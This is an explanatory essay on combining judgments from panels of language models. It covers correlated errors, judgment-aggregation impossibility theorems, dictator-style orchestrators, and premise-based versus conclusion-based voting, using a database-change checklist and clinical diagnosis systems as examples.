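All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items; independent errors would have produced fewer than one. The majority was right 72.0% of the time and the best single model 71.8%. The predicted figure for independent voters with the same error patterns was about 94%.

People disagree about many of these sentences, so some of the shared "errors" may be defensible readings. Disagreement can't explain all of them, because the effective number of votes was still only 2.67 on items where at least 80% of the annotators agreed. It was 1.99 on a separate task where models chose the better of two responses. Asking the models to reason step by step slightly reduced their independence.

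Kohli's panel included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which newer models have since overtaken, but there is little reason to expect better models to be more independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions from one leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. More accurate models gave the same wrong answer more often, even when they came from different companies.

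More recent tests gave similar results. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although 98.4% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one model. In *SLMJury*, the best panel of three judges beat the best single judge by only 0.06 percentage points.

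Models' errors are also correlated when they make numerical estimates. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.771 among three models on 568 forecasting questions, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.827 among 15 small models making rough estimates of unfamiliar quantities, or 0.64 to 0.67 on measures that limit the effect of extreme values. Repeated runs of one model varied independently around its average answer to a question, but they shared any error in that average. Averaging more runs can therefore remove the random variation but not the shared error.

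Using models from different providers does not reliably reduce shared errors. Kohli's three most correlated pairs each combined models from different companies, and the study of rough estimates found no clear difference between pairs from the same family and other pairs. Some pairs do share few errors, however. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) illustrates its measure with four pairs of models on difficult science questions. Among comparisons in which at least one model was wrong, the share in which both gave the same wrong answer ranged from 2.1% to 46.5%. A designer should therefore measure the overlap for the actual panel instead of inferring it from which companies made the models.

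Shared errors can make a small panel more consistent without making it more accurate. Suppose three models, each 80% accurate, return identical judgment sets on 39.1% of changes and answer independently on the rest. This gives the error correlation that Kohli measured and lowers the contradiction rate for changes that meet both requirements from 9.8% to 6.0%. If the models always made the same errors, the rate would be zero, but the panel would be no more accurate than a single model. These figures are only illustrations, because a contradiction also depends on whether a model that is wrong about P tends to be wrong about Q. None of the studies above measured this, since they compare models' errors on the same question.

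Giving more accurate models more weight doesn't generally prevent the contradiction. *Beyond Majority Voting* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, 2026) proves that if errors are independent, the most accurate rule for a two-option question weights each model by ln(*x*/(1 − *x*)), where *x* is its accuracy. For models with accuracies of 80%, 75% and 70%, the weights are about 1.39, 1.10 and 0.85. Any two of these models outweigh the third, so the weighted vote gives the same results as an ordinary majority vote, including the contradictions. With accuracies of 90%, 70% and 70%, the first model outweighs the other two together. It then decides every answer, which avoids the contradiction by making the other models irrelevant.

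### Models that contradict themselves

All these calculations assume that each model's own answers are consistent. *Logically Consistent Language Models via Neuro-Symbolic Integration* (Calanzone, Teso and Vergari, 2025) describes several ways to test this. One is to ask about a statement and its negation separately and check that the model accepts exactly one. Another is to ask about two statements when the first implies the second, and check that the model doesn't accept the first and reject the second. Llama 2 70B answered "true" when asked whether an albatross is an organism and also when asked whether it is not one. That model dates from 2023, so the example is weak evidence of how often current models fail.

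A single model's comparisons show the same fault when its preferences form a cycle like Condorcet's. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found such cycles in GPT-4-Turbo's preferences, generally more when the systems being compared performed similarly. GPT-3.5-Turbo was worse. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) summarises earlier research as showing that cycles are common and that weaker judges produce more. Better models probably produce fewer cycles, but a designer shouldn't assume they produce none.

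The way a program asks its questions can matter as much as the choice of model. In an extreme case, the program asks about P, Q and R in separate calls, all three are true, and a model answers each correctly 80% of the time with independent errors. The model's answers violate the policy 41.6% of the time. Majority voting among three such models reduces the rate to 26.0%, and a larger panel would bring it towards zero, because here each model is more likely than not to be right about R itself. If the program instead asked each model only about P and Q and computed that model's answer on R, each model's judgments would be consistent, and the panel's contradiction rate would be the 9.8% calculated earlier.

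### Detecting contradictions in free text

If the models return yes/no answers and the policy is explicit, a few lines of code can find every contradiction. Many panels instead produce reports in ordinary language. A program must then extract the claims and use another model to check whether they can all be true, and that model will sometimes be wrong.

Checking the claims two at a time misses minimal inconsistent sets of three or more, such as the one in the database example. Checking every subset quickly becomes impractical, since 30 claims have more than a billion subsets. *Foundations of Global Consistency Checking with Noisy LLM Oracles* (He, Kirschbaum and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) instead uses a search that repeatedly divides the claims in two.

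Suppose a log contains the three majority verdicts from the database example and an irrelevant claim, that the change was submitted on Tuesday. The checker finds that the four claims conflict under the policy, then searches for the claims responsible. "Tested" and "can be undone" are compatible, so the conflict must involve at least one of the other two claims. Adding "may not be applied" produces a contradiction without the claim about Tuesday, so the checker discards the Tuesday claim. It then tests "may not be applied" with each of the other two claims separately and finds no conflict. The three claims therefore form a minimal inconsistent set, since all of them are needed to produce the contradiction. After finding such sets, the checker removes a small number of claims, enough to resolve every conflict.

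He and colleagues tested this on groups of about 30 claims, using five models as checkers. On one dataset, asking a model to pick out the largest consistent group in a single step preserved 60% to 93% of the sound claims, depending on the model. The divided search preserved 97.5% to 99.5%, and 94% to 97% of the claims it kept were sound. These results support using the method for long lists. They don't establish how well it finds three-way conflicts like the one in the database example, because the contradictions planted in that dataset were all between two claims.

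An imperfect checker also distorts any attempt to measure how often contradictions occur. Suppose 6% of a panel's records are inconsistent, and the checker misses 10% of those while wrongly flagging 5% of the consistent ones. It will flag 10.1% of all records, and nearly half of the flags will be false. If the designer knows the two error rates from a hand-checked sample, the true rate can be recovered by subtracting the false-alarm rate from the flagged rate and dividing by one minus the sum of the error rates:

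(0.101 − 0.05) / (1 − 0.05 − 0.10) = 0.06.

Repeating each check and taking the majority may not reduce the errors much, because, as He and colleagues acknowledge, a model's mistakes may be systematic.

### The missing count

There appears to be no published count of how often majorities in a panel of language models contradict one another on connected questions. The nearest figure comes from *Beyond Arrow* (2026), which found majority cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects of a widely used knowledge benchmark. However, the language models in that study were the candidates, and the voters were performance measures such as accuracy, running time and output length, which often rank models differently. A subject also counted as cyclic if any combination of three measures produced even one cycle among any three models. The result shows that cycles are easy to find by searching many combinations, but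 it does not estimate how often a panel of judges would produce one.

A team that already runs a panel and keeps each model's answers could count the contradictions directly with little extra work. It would take the majority answer to each question, compare these answers with the policy and record the proportion of cases in which they violate it. It would need to count separately the cases in which some model contradicted itself, since the theorem doesn't cover those. With 1,000 independent cases, the team could estimate a rate of about 6% to within roughly 1.5 percentage points.

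## One orchestrator decides for the panel

A team can remove every contradiction from its panel's records by letting one model decide, provided that model's answers are always consistent. This design gives up anonymity, the condition that the result doesn't depend on which model gave which answer. Smaller departures from anonymity, such as giving better models more weight, don't solve the problem. As long as the other conditions hold, contradictions remain possible unless a single model decides everything.

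### Dictatorship in the formal sense

An aggregation rule is a *dictatorship* if it always outputs the judgment set of one model, fixed in advance. In symbols, there is a model *i* such that F(J₁, …, Jₙ) = Jᵢ for every profile. The term describes only how the output depends on the inputs, so a model whose judgments have matched every output so far isn't a dictator if the output would differ from its judgments on some other profile.

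A dictatorship violates anonymity but meets the theorem's other three conditions. It gives an output for every profile, as universal domain requires. It satisfies systematicity because the program fills in every column the same way, by copying model *i*'s entry. Its output is complete, consistent and deductively closed because model *i*'s judgment set is. Anonymity fails because the result depends on which model gives which answers. If C is the dictator in the database example, the system approves the change, but it rejects the change if A and C swap answers, even though the totals stay the same.

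Whichever model decides in that example, the recorded answers differ from the majority's on exactly one question. If A decides, the record is that the change can't be undone. If B decides, it is that the change wasn't tested, and if C decides, it is that the change may go ahead. In each case the other two models gave the opposite answer.

### Why unequal weights don't help

Suppose the team trusts A most and C least, and gives A, B and C weights of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. The panel accepts any proposition supported by models with more than half the total weight.

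| | Weight | P: tested | Q: can be undone | R: may be applied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.40 | yes | no | no |
| Model B | 0.35 | no | yes | no |
| Model C | 0.25 | yes | yes | yes |
| Weight in favour | | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.25 |

The panel still accepts P and Q and rejects R because, as with the accuracy-based weights described earlier, any two models outweigh the third. In a panel of three, this is true unless one model has at least half the weight. A model with more than half is a dictator, and a model with exactly half ties with the other two whenever they both disagree with it.

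Raising the threshold doesn't help either. If a proposition needs more than 0.60 to be accepted, the panel accepts P and not-R but leaves Q undecided, even though those two verdicts and the policy together entail that the change can't be undone.

Larger panels allow weightings that are neither majority voting nor dictatorship. Suppose a senior model has three votes and four junior models have one each, and a proposition needs four of the seven votes to pass. The senior model accepts both P and Q, one junior accepts only P, another accepts only Q, and the other two accept neither. P and Q get four votes each, but R gets only the senior model's three, so the panel again contradicts itself by accepting P and Q while rejecting R.

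A short proof shows that every such scheme fails on some profile. A set of models is a *winning coalition* if the panel accepts a proposition whenever exactly those models accept it. Under systematicity, the same coalitions win on every proposition, including negations.

1. If a coalition wins, the models outside it don't, and if it loses, they do. When exactly the coalition accepts P, the rest accept not-P, and the panel has to accept one of the two and not the other.
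2. The whole panel is a winning coalition. Suppose it weren't, and every model answered as A does, accepting P, not-Q and not-R. The panel would reject all three and so record not-P, Q and R, which violates the policy. By step 1, the empty coalition therefore loses.
3. The overlap of two winning coalitions also wins. Let the models in both coalitions accept P, Q and R. Let those in only the first accept P alone, those in only the second accept Q alone, and everyone else accept nothing. The first coalition carries P and the second carries Q, so the panel must accept R. But only the models in the overlap accept R, so the overlap must be a winning coalition.
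4. Now take the overlap of all the winning coalitions. By step 3 it wins, so by step 2 it contains at least one model, *i*. Every winning coalition includes *i*. A coalition without *i* therefore loses, and by step 1 a coalition with *i* wins. The panel accepts exactly what *i* accepts.

With the weights in the table, the coalitions {A, C} and {B, C} both win. By step 3, C would then have to win alone, even though it has only a quarter of the weight. The database example is the profile from step 3 for these two coalitions.

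List sketches a version of this proof for other agendas. Those agendas may not contain a proposition like R whose supporters are exactly the overlap, so this version needs an extra step showing that a winning coalition still wins when more models join it.

### The published theorems

*Logical Constraints on Judgement Aggregation* (Pauly and van Hees, 2006) proves the result for the database checklist. As Mongin restates it in a review of the field, if the agenda contains two distinct atomic propositions (ones with no "and", "or" or "not" in them) and their conjunction, only a dictatorship satisfies universal domain, collective rationality and systematicity. List and Pettit's theorem follows because a dictatorship isn't anonymous.

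*Arrow's theorem in judgment aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2005) extends the result to any *minimally connected* agenda. Such an agenda has a minimal inconsistent set with at least three members, and a minimal inconsistent set that becomes consistent when we negate some even number of its members. The set {P, Q, not-R} meets both conditions, because it has three members and negating P and Q gives {not-P, not-Q, not-R}, the consistent answers of a model that rejects everything. The second condition excludes agendas connected only by "not" and "if and only if", on which the odd-number rule works.

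Their Theorem 1 states that, for a minimally connected agenda, every rule satisfying universal domain, collective rationality and systematicity is a dictatorship or an *inverse dictatorship*. An inverse dictatorship accepts the negation of everything that one fixed model accepts. It fails on the database checklist because reversing A's answers gives an inconsistent set: "not tested, can be undone, may be applied". But on some agendas, reversing a consistent set always gives another consistent set. For example, a reversed ranking is still a ranking.

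Theorem 2 replaces systematicity with independence and *unanimity*, the condition that the panel accepts any proposition that every model accepts. If the agenda is also *path-connected*, only dictatorships satisfy the theorem's conditions. An agenda is path-connected if a chain of entailments leads from any proposition in it to any other, where each link may use other propositions from the agenda as background assumptions.

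Path-connectedness explains why the veto rule worked on the three-question checklist and failed once the team added a question about backups. With three questions, a "yes" can force a "no". For example, if the change was tested but may not be applied, then it can't be undone. But a "no" never forces a "yes", so a rule can safely make "no" easier to reach. Once the backup question is added, a "no" on reversibility forces a "yes" on the backup for a tested change. Chains of entailment then connect all the propositions, and Theorem 2 leaves only dictatorships.

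A designer might still hope to vary the weights by question, so that A decides whether the change was tested and B decides whether it can be undone. This keeps independence but gives up neutrality. In the example, A accepts P and B accepts Q, so the panel has to accept R, even though A and B both reject it. The panel would be accepting R on C's vote alone, and independence would require it to do the same when A and B reject everything.

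Nehring and Puppe show that when the answers on the reasons always settle the decision, the only consistent question-by-question rules are *oligarchic*, and many are dictatorial. On the database checklist, an oligarchy can be a fixed group of models that can each veto any "yes". If A and C hold the vetoes, the panel records that the change was tested, can't be undone and may not be applied. If all three models hold one, the result is the veto rule, which Nehring and Puppe identify as the only anonymous rule of this kind for such a case.

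In these theorems, consistency requires dictatorship only when the aggregation rule must also satisfy systematicity or independence. Mongin argues that systematicity has no moral or rational justification of its own and is useful mainly for technical reasons. That seems right for AI panels, because the votes on P and Q are relevant to R.

### Orchestrators that ignore the panel

Engineers use the word "orchestrator" for several arrangements, most of which are not dictatorships. An orchestrator is a dictator in the strict sense if its output never depends on the other models' answers. A team can create a dictator by accident if it weights models by accuracy and one model's weight exceeds the combined weight of all the others.

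The accuracy lost by letting one model decide depends on how often the models make the same errors. If three models are each 80% accurate and err independently, replacing the majority with one model lowers accuracy on a single question from 89.6% to 80%. With real models the loss can be much smaller, since in several of the tests described earlier the majority barely beat the best single model or did worse. A team that knows which model is best may therefore lose little by letting it decide, but the team then has no reason to pay for the other models. A compromised orchestrator would also control every verdict.

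### Orchestrators that read the reports and then judge

More often, the orchestrator reads what the other models have written before it decides. Suppose it first judges the database change to be reversible, then reads in A's report that the rollback script omits a table. It revises that judgment and records that the change was tested, can't be undone and must not be applied. The orchestrator isn't a dictator, because a different report from A could have produced a different record.

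The rule is still a dictatorship if we count as inputs the views that the models hold after the reports circulate, because the result always matches the orchestrator's view. If we instead count the views they held beforehand, the result can differ from the orchestrator's initial view. Both descriptions are correct, but the second is more useful to a designer because it shows that the other models' work can affect the result.

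If the panel's initial views are treated as the inputs, this arrangement gives up independence, because the orchestrator can use the reports on P and Q when it judges R. An aggregation rule is formally a function, so it must give the same output whenever the inputs are the same. This arrangement may not qualify, because a language model may answer differently on a second run or when the reports arrive in another order.

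An orchestrator also doesn't guarantee the consistency that made dictatorship attractive. The theorem assumes that the dictator's judgments are consistent, but an actual orchestrator can reason inconsistently. If it summarises the panel faithfully, it would report that most models judge that the change was tested, most judge that it can be undone and most oppose it, and it could then adopt these contradictory judgments as its verdict. A program should check the orchestrator's record against the policy, as it would check a majority record.

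*Thinking Like a Clinician* (2026) describes a clinical diagnosis system whose prompts follow this design. For each ambiguous diagnosis, one model simulates a two-round debate between a supporter (the "Angel Agent") and a sceptic (the "Devil Agent"). The same model then acts as "Final Arbiter" and upholds, rejects or modifies the diagnosis. Because each debate covers only one diagnosis, the arbiter has to make sure that the final list is consistent.

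Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, is better documented. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated panel of doctors in which one language model plays all five roles. Dr. Hypothesis keeps a ranked list of the three most likely conditions, and Dr. Test-Chooser picks tests that would distinguish between them. Dr. Challenger looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis, Dr. Stewardship vetoes expensive tests that would reveal little, and Dr. Checklist checks that the panel's reasoning is consistent. After a structured debate, the panel "reaches consensus" on whether to ask a question, order a test or commit to a diagnosis.

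One model writes every part, so the consensus is that model's conclusion after it has argued several sides, and the description includes no vote count. The most accurate variant runs several such panels independently and gives their results to a further panel. That panel acts as an adjudicator. It reads the candidate answers and selects the final diagnosis, and no panel's answer wins automatically.

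In the 2025 tests, on 304 difficult published cases, OpenAI's o3 model alone was right 78.6% of the time, and its tests and visits cost $7,850 per case. With a single simulated panel, it was right 81.9% of the time at $4,735 per case, and with several panels and a final adjudicator, 85.5% at $7,184. The single panel's saving over o3 alone was statistically significant, but its gain in accuracy wasn't. The gain in accuracy with several panels and an adjudicator was significant, but we can't tell how much the adjudicator contributed, because the extra panels also ordered more tests.

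A later version appeared in *Science* in October 2026. Its abstract, quoted in *Microsoft claims new AI diagnosis tool up to 4 times more accurate* (2026), gives accuracies of 83.2% on the difficult cases and 80.3% on emergency admissions, compared with 36.1% and 46.8% for generalist physicians. Most of this advantage comes from the underlying model rather than the orchestrator. Infobae's *Microsoft afirma que su IA diagnosticó casos médicos complejos más del doble* (2026) reports that GPT-5 alone was right on 78.9% of the difficult cases. The orchestrator added about four percentage points to accuracy on these cases and cut the cost by about $3,000 per case, but made almost no difference on emergency admissions. The benchmark scores only one final diagnosis per case, so it doesn't test consistency.

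### Orchestrators that rule only on conflicts

A more limited orchestrator keeps the majority record when it is consistent and decides only when it isn't. With three models and the database checklist, it would decide six of the 64 profiles. List and Pettit consider this more realistic than full dictatorship and compare it with the authority of company directors. They point out that it violates systematicity as well as anonymity.

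The second breach is that the verdict on R can change when only the votes on P and Q change. Suppose C is the orchestrator. In the database example, C alone accepts R, but the majorities conflict, so the system follows C and approves the change. If A and B instead reject all three propositions while C still accepts them, the votes on R are the same as before, but the majorities are now consistent, so the system rejects the change.

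This arrangement keeps most of the benefit of voting, but a member of the panel is a poor choice of orchestrator. If a change meets both requirements and each of three models judges each premise correctly 80% of the time, with independent errors, one model deciding alone gets the whole record right 64% of the time. Majority voting gets it right 70.5% of the time and produces a contradictory record in another 9.8% of cases. A contradiction occurs only when two of the three models have made a mistake, so an orchestrator drawn from the panel has the right answers in only a third of these cases, which raises the share of correct records to 73.7%.

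An equally accurate fourth model that did not vote would be right in 64% of conflicts and raise the share to 76.7%. The advantage shrinks if this model tends to err on the same changes as the voting models. Still, the calculation favours sending conflicts to a model that examines the evidence afresh over one that has already voted.

List and Pettit suggest making the orchestrator's power provisional, so that members can appeal if enough of them think it has used that power badly. The threshold for an appeal needs to be chosen carefully. In the database example, every record the policy permits contradicts two of the three models on at least one question. If two objections to any single verdict were enough for an appeal, every conflict like this would go to appeal, whatever the orchestrator decided.

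### What central coordination changes

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest controlled comparison of orchestrated and unorchestrated systems. It covers 260 configurations on six benchmarks, which include web browsing, financial analysis, planning in a game and software engineering. The models came from three providers and worked either as a single agent or in one of four multi-agent arrangements. In the independent arrangement, agents work in isolation and a program combines their results. In the centralised one, agents communicate through an orchestrator. In the other two, agents communicate directly, and one of these also has an orchestrator. Prompts, tools and computing budgets were the same throughout.

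Independent agents amplified errors in their traces, the step-by-step records of their work, by a factor of 17.2, compared with 4.4 under central coordination. Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to the orchestrator, which can catch a worker's mistake before it enters the combined result.

Performance depended on the task. In financial reasoning, where the work divides into parts, central coordination improved on a single agent by 80.8%. On the planning benchmark, where each step constrains the next, every multi-agent arrangement did worse than a single agent, by between 39% and 70%. The 70% loss came from independent agents on a different task, so comparing it with the 80.8% gain doesn't measure the effect of adding an orchestrator.

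Extra agents also tended to reduce performance on tasks where a single agent already scored above about 45%. This fits the results for MAI-DxO, which added 11 percentage points on average across the models in the 2025 tests but only about four to GPT-5. Current models exceed that threshold on many more tasks than 2025 models did, so adding an orchestrator purely for accuracy probably helps less now.

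None of these figures measures the effect of dictatorship. A dictator disregards the other models' answers, whereas the orchestrators in this experiment were useful because they received the workers' output and could correct it. The benchmarks also score task completion, not whether a panel's verdicts on connected questions are consistent. To measure the effect of dictatorship, an experimenter would have to collect one set of answers from a panel, apply different decision rules to it, and compare how often each rule produced correct and consistent verdicts.

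## Voting on the premises and deriving the conclusion

The database policy fixes the answer on R once the panel has answered P and Q, so the panel doesn't need to vote on R. The *premise-based procedure* relies on this. The designer names some propositions as premises, the program takes a majority vote on each premise, and a fixed rule in the code derives every other answer. List and Pettit call this the priority strategy. It gives up systematicity, because the program no longer treats R as it treats P and Q.

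In the *conclusion-based procedure*, each model works out R for itself, and the program takes a majority vote on R alone. The panel records nothing about P or Q. The two procedures give opposite results on the standing example.

| | P: tested | Q: can be undone | R: may be applied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes in favour | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Premise-based result | yes, by vote | yes, by vote | yes, by rule |
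| Conclusion-based result | no answer | no answer | no, by vote |

With premise voting, the system applies the change even though only model C would apply it on its own, while conclusion voting leaves the database unchanged. The two procedures disagree exactly when majority voting on all three questions would produce a contradiction, so the contradiction rates calculated earlier are also the rates at which the choice of procedure changes the outcome.

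The verdict on R can change when the votes on P and Q change, even if the votes on R stay the same, as with an orchestrator that rules only on conflicts. Independence holds only for the premises, where each verdict depends only on the votes on that premise.

Premise voting has the practical advantage of tolerating some models with inconsistent judgments, even though the theorem assumes that every judge is consistent. The program never asks a model about R, so a model that accepts P and Q but would wrongly reject R can't introduce that error into the record.

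### Why the answers are consistent, and when some are missing

Premises are *logically independent* if every combination of "yes" and "no" answers to them could be true. P and Q are independent because a change can be tested or untested and, either way, can be reversible or not. Suppose an odd number of models each answer "yes" or "no" to every premise.

1. The majority gives exactly one answer to each premise.
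2. Because the premises are independent, there is a possible situation in which all of those answers are true.
3. Anything that follows from those answers is also true in that situation. The premises and everything the program derives from them can therefore all be true together, which is what consistency requires.

An even-numbered panel needs a rule for breaking ties on the premises, but the argument is otherwise the same. The premises must be logically independent of one another. If the designer named P, Q and R as premises, the panel would again vote on every question, and the original contradiction would return.

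The proof doesn't guarantee an answer to every question. Suppose the policy said only that a change may *not* be applied unless it was tested and can be undone. A "no" on either premise would still rule the change out, but two "yes" answers would leave R open, because there could be other objections. List's condition that the premises form a *logical basis* prevents such gaps. It requires the premises to be independent and every combination of answers to them to settle the rest of the agenda. *Complexity of Judgment Aggregation* (2014) imposes the same restriction on the conclusions. The database policy meets List's condition, so for that policy the procedure satisfies universal domain, anonymity and collective rationality. Conclusion voting never satisfies all three on this agenda, because it leaves P and Q unanswered.

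### Which propositions count as premises

List and Pettit warn that the propositions themselves don't determine which of them are premises. People differ over which questions are easier to answer directly, so "one individual's conclusion may be another's premise".

The database example shows how much can depend on this. Suppose the panel votes on P and R, and the program derives Q. The panel records that the change was tested and may not be applied, and the program infers that it can't be undone. The models' answers haven't changed, but the system now leaves the database alone. (This choice also leaves a gap. If the panel rejects both P and R, the policy doesn't settle Q.)

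There is a good reason to prefer P and Q as the premises for this policy. The policy defines R in terms of them, so any evidence that bears on R under the policy must bear on P or Q. An engineer can also check test logs and rollback scripts, but there is no separate fact about permission to look up. That reason doesn't apply when the questions only constrain one another. Dietrich and List make this point about numerical estimates, where a program can take the median of each premise variable and compute the other variables from those medians. In their GDP example, each choice of premises gives a consistent but different forecast.

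| Variables the program takes medians of | Output per worker (€ thousand) | Workers (million) | GDP (€ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output per worker, workers | 106 | 26 | 2,756 |
| Workers, GDP | 111.5 | 26 | 2,900 |
| Output per worker, GDP | 106 | 27.4 | 2,900 |

They think choosing the premises poses no problem when some variables clearly depend on others, but that the variables in an economy or a climate system may not divide this way.

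Even with a clear definition, the group must still choose how detailed the premises should be. The philosophers Bovens and Rabinowicz point out in *Democracy and Argument* that premise voting can give different results depending on how far back in the reasoning the group votes. For example, a change might count as tested if it passed on a copy of the database *or* on the staging server, and as reversible if there is a backup *or* a rollback script.

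| | Passed on copy | Passed on staging | Backup | Rollback script | Tested | Can be undone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | yes | no | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Model B | no | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Model C | no | no | no | no | no | no |
| Majority | no | no | no | no | yes | yes |

If the panel votes on the two broad questions, the system applies the change. If it votes on the four detailed ones, the panel's answer to each is "no" and the system refuses, even though A and B both approve. But conclusion voting approves the change whichever list the models reason from.

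The designer should therefore fix the list of premises before any votes come in, because someone who could choose their level of detail afterwards could sometimes choose the outcome. The more general method of deciding the questions in a fixed order has the same problem.

### How often each procedure is right

Suppose three models each judge each premise correctly 80% of the time, and all their errors are independent. A majority is right about a given premise with probability

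0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896.

If the change meets both requirements, premise voting approves it only when the majority is right about both, which has a probability of 0.896² = 0.803. It wrongly refuses the other 19.7%. Under conclusion voting, each model approves the change only if it is right about both premises, with probability 0.8² = 0.64. At least two of the three approve with probability

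0.64³ + 3 × 0.64² × 0.36 = 0.705,

so conclusion voting wrongly refuses 29.5%.

Now suppose the change was tested but can't be undone. Premise voting wrongly approves it if the majority is right about the test and wrong about reversibility, with probability 0.896 × 0.104 = 0.093. Under conclusion voting, a single model approves with probability 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, and at least two approve with probability

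0.16³ + 3 × 0.16² × 0.84 = 0.069.

The same method gives the figures for a change that fails both requirements.

| The change | Wrong decision | Premise voting | Conclusion voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meets both requirements | Refuse it | 19.7% | 29.5% |
| Fails exactly one | Approve it | 9.3% | 6.9% |
| Fails both | Approve it | 1.1% | 0.5% |

This pattern doesn't depend on the 80% figure. As List shows, whenever a majority accepts the conclusion, that same majority accepts both premises, so premise voting approves too. But premise voting can also approve when conclusion voting refuses, because the majorities for the two premises may consist of different models. Conclusion voting is therefore stricter for any policy of this form. It does at least as well as premise voting when the right answer is "refuse" and no better when the right answer is "approve".

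Longer checklists widen the gap. With ten requirements, and models that are 90% accurate on each, premise voting refuses 24.7% of the changes that meet all ten, and conclusion voting refuses 72.0%. If a change fails exactly one of the ten, premise voting approves it 2.2% of the time and conclusion voting 0.4%. The gap is wider still with a large panel of less accurate models. With 101 models that are 65% accurate on each of two requirements, premise voting approves more than 99% of the changes that meet both, and conclusion voting approves about 6%.

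### What this means for risky actions

Which procedure is better depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. Suppose half of all proposed changes meet both requirements and half fail exactly one. For every 200 changes, three 80%-accurate models wrongly refuse about 9.8 fewer under premise voting than under conclusion voting, but wrongly approve about 2.5 more. Conclusion voting is therefore better if a wrongful approval is more than four times as harmful as a wrongful refusal. If nine in ten changes meet both requirements, that threshold rises to 36 times.

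Premise voting is clearly better for an ordinary change that would cause a day's delay if wrongly refused and take an hour to repair if wrongly applied. For a change that could destroy customer records, even a ratio of 36 seems easy to exceed, so conclusion voting is safer. But a panel that approves 6.9% of the changes with one fault still isn't safe enough for such an action.

A team could raise the threshold on the premises instead. *Complexity of Judgment Aggregation* mentions a wider class of premise-based procedures that needn't use majority voting, which Dietrich and Mongin studied in 2010. If every premise requires unanimous support, the result is the veto rule described earlier. Three 80%-accurate models then approve only 0.4% of the changes with one fault, but they refuse 73.8% of the sound ones. This could still work if a refusal sends the change to an engineer and risky changes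 are rare.

These calculations assume that the models err independently, which is optimistic. Kohli found that nine judges carried about two votes' worth of information, and when models share errors, both procedures gain less from voting. In the earlier illustration, three models return identical judgment sets on 39.1% of changes and answer independently on the rest. Premise voting then wrongly refuses 26.1% of sound changes, and conclusion voting 32.1%. Wrongful approvals of changes with one fault rise to 11.9% under premise voting and 10.4% under conclusion voting. The ranking of the two procedures stays the same, but the differences between them shrink.

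### Being right for the right reasons

Bovens and Rabinowicz (2006), in *Democratic Answers to Complex Questions*, compare premise voting with conclusion voting on how reliably a group reaches the correct decision, and on how reliably it does so without a mistake about the premises. They prove that premise voting is always better on the second standard. If only the decision matters, conclusion voting is sometimes more reliable, though premise voting does better in most cases.

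In one example, a university department must decide whether a colleague merits tenure, which requires both good teaching and good research. Conclusion voting does better than premise voting when there are few voters, their judgment is weak and candidates seldom meet the standards. Under those conditions, more candidates should be refused, and voters make more mistakes that happen to lead to a refusal.

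The database panel fits this pattern. If each requirement is met half the time, independently of the other, premise voting makes the wrong decision on 9.9% of changes and conclusion voting on 10.9%. Premise voting stops being more accurate only if each requirement is met less than about 38% of the time, the rate at which roughly one change in seven deserves approval. A team whose proposed changes are mostly sound is well above that rate, so it would make fewer errors with premise voting.

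Premise voting meets the more demanding standard when the majority is right about each premise, which happens 80.3% of the time whether or not the change is sound. Conclusion voting records no premises, so Bovens and Rabinowicz count it as successful only when most of the voters are individually right about both, which happens 70.5% of the time.

The reasons matter to whoever has to act on a refusal. Suppose again that a change was tested but can't be undone. Premise voting correctly refuses it 90.7% of the time. In 9.3% of all such cases, though, the panel also records that the change wasn't tested, so an engineer repairs the rollback script but also runs a needless test. In another 1.1%, the panel gets both premises wrong, so the engineer repeats the tests and leaves the broken script alone. Conclusion voting refuses the change slightly more often, 93.1% of the time, but doesn't show the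 engineer what to fix.

Hartmann and Sprenger (2012), in *Judgment aggregation and the problem of tracking the truth*, object that this comparison is unfair to the rival procedure, because Bovens and Rabinowicz treat it as failing whenever no single judgment set has the support of more than half the voters. A fairer rival would adopt whichever complete judgment set the most voters submit, with a fixed way to break ties. For three 80%-accurate models that answer independently, that rule gets the whole record right 75.4% of the time, compared with 70.5% when a majority is required and 80.3% for premise voting.

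Hartmann and Sprenger also prove that premise voting is more likely to get the whole record right than any other *unbiased* rule, provided that the voters are independent, equally accurate and better than chance. A rule is unbiased if reversing a premise question, say from "Was it tested?" to "Was it left untested?", reverses the recorded answer. An unbiased rule is equally reliable whichever combination of premises is true, so it is enough to compare the rules when every combination is equally likely. The best guess is then the combination that the votes make most probable, and with independent errors this is the majority answer on each premise.

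The result strongly supports premise voting as a way to establish facts. It is not an argument against a deliberately cautious rule, such as requiring unanimity before approval, because that bias is intended. Hartmann and Sprenger concede that premise voting can adopt a judgment set that hardly anyone in the group holds. With three or more premises, it can approve a proposal that every model rejects.

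### Systems that judge criteria separately

Several recent systems ask models about separate criteria and compute the verdict with a formula. *GAPS* (2025), a benchmark for AI clinicians, comes close to the textbook procedure. Three language models with different architectures check an answer against each element of a rubric. Some elements reward sound content, and others penalise the answer if it endorses, implies or fails to refute an unsafe recommendation. The models decide each element by majority vote, but the overall score, between 0 and 1, is calculated from those results with fixed weights rather than voted on.

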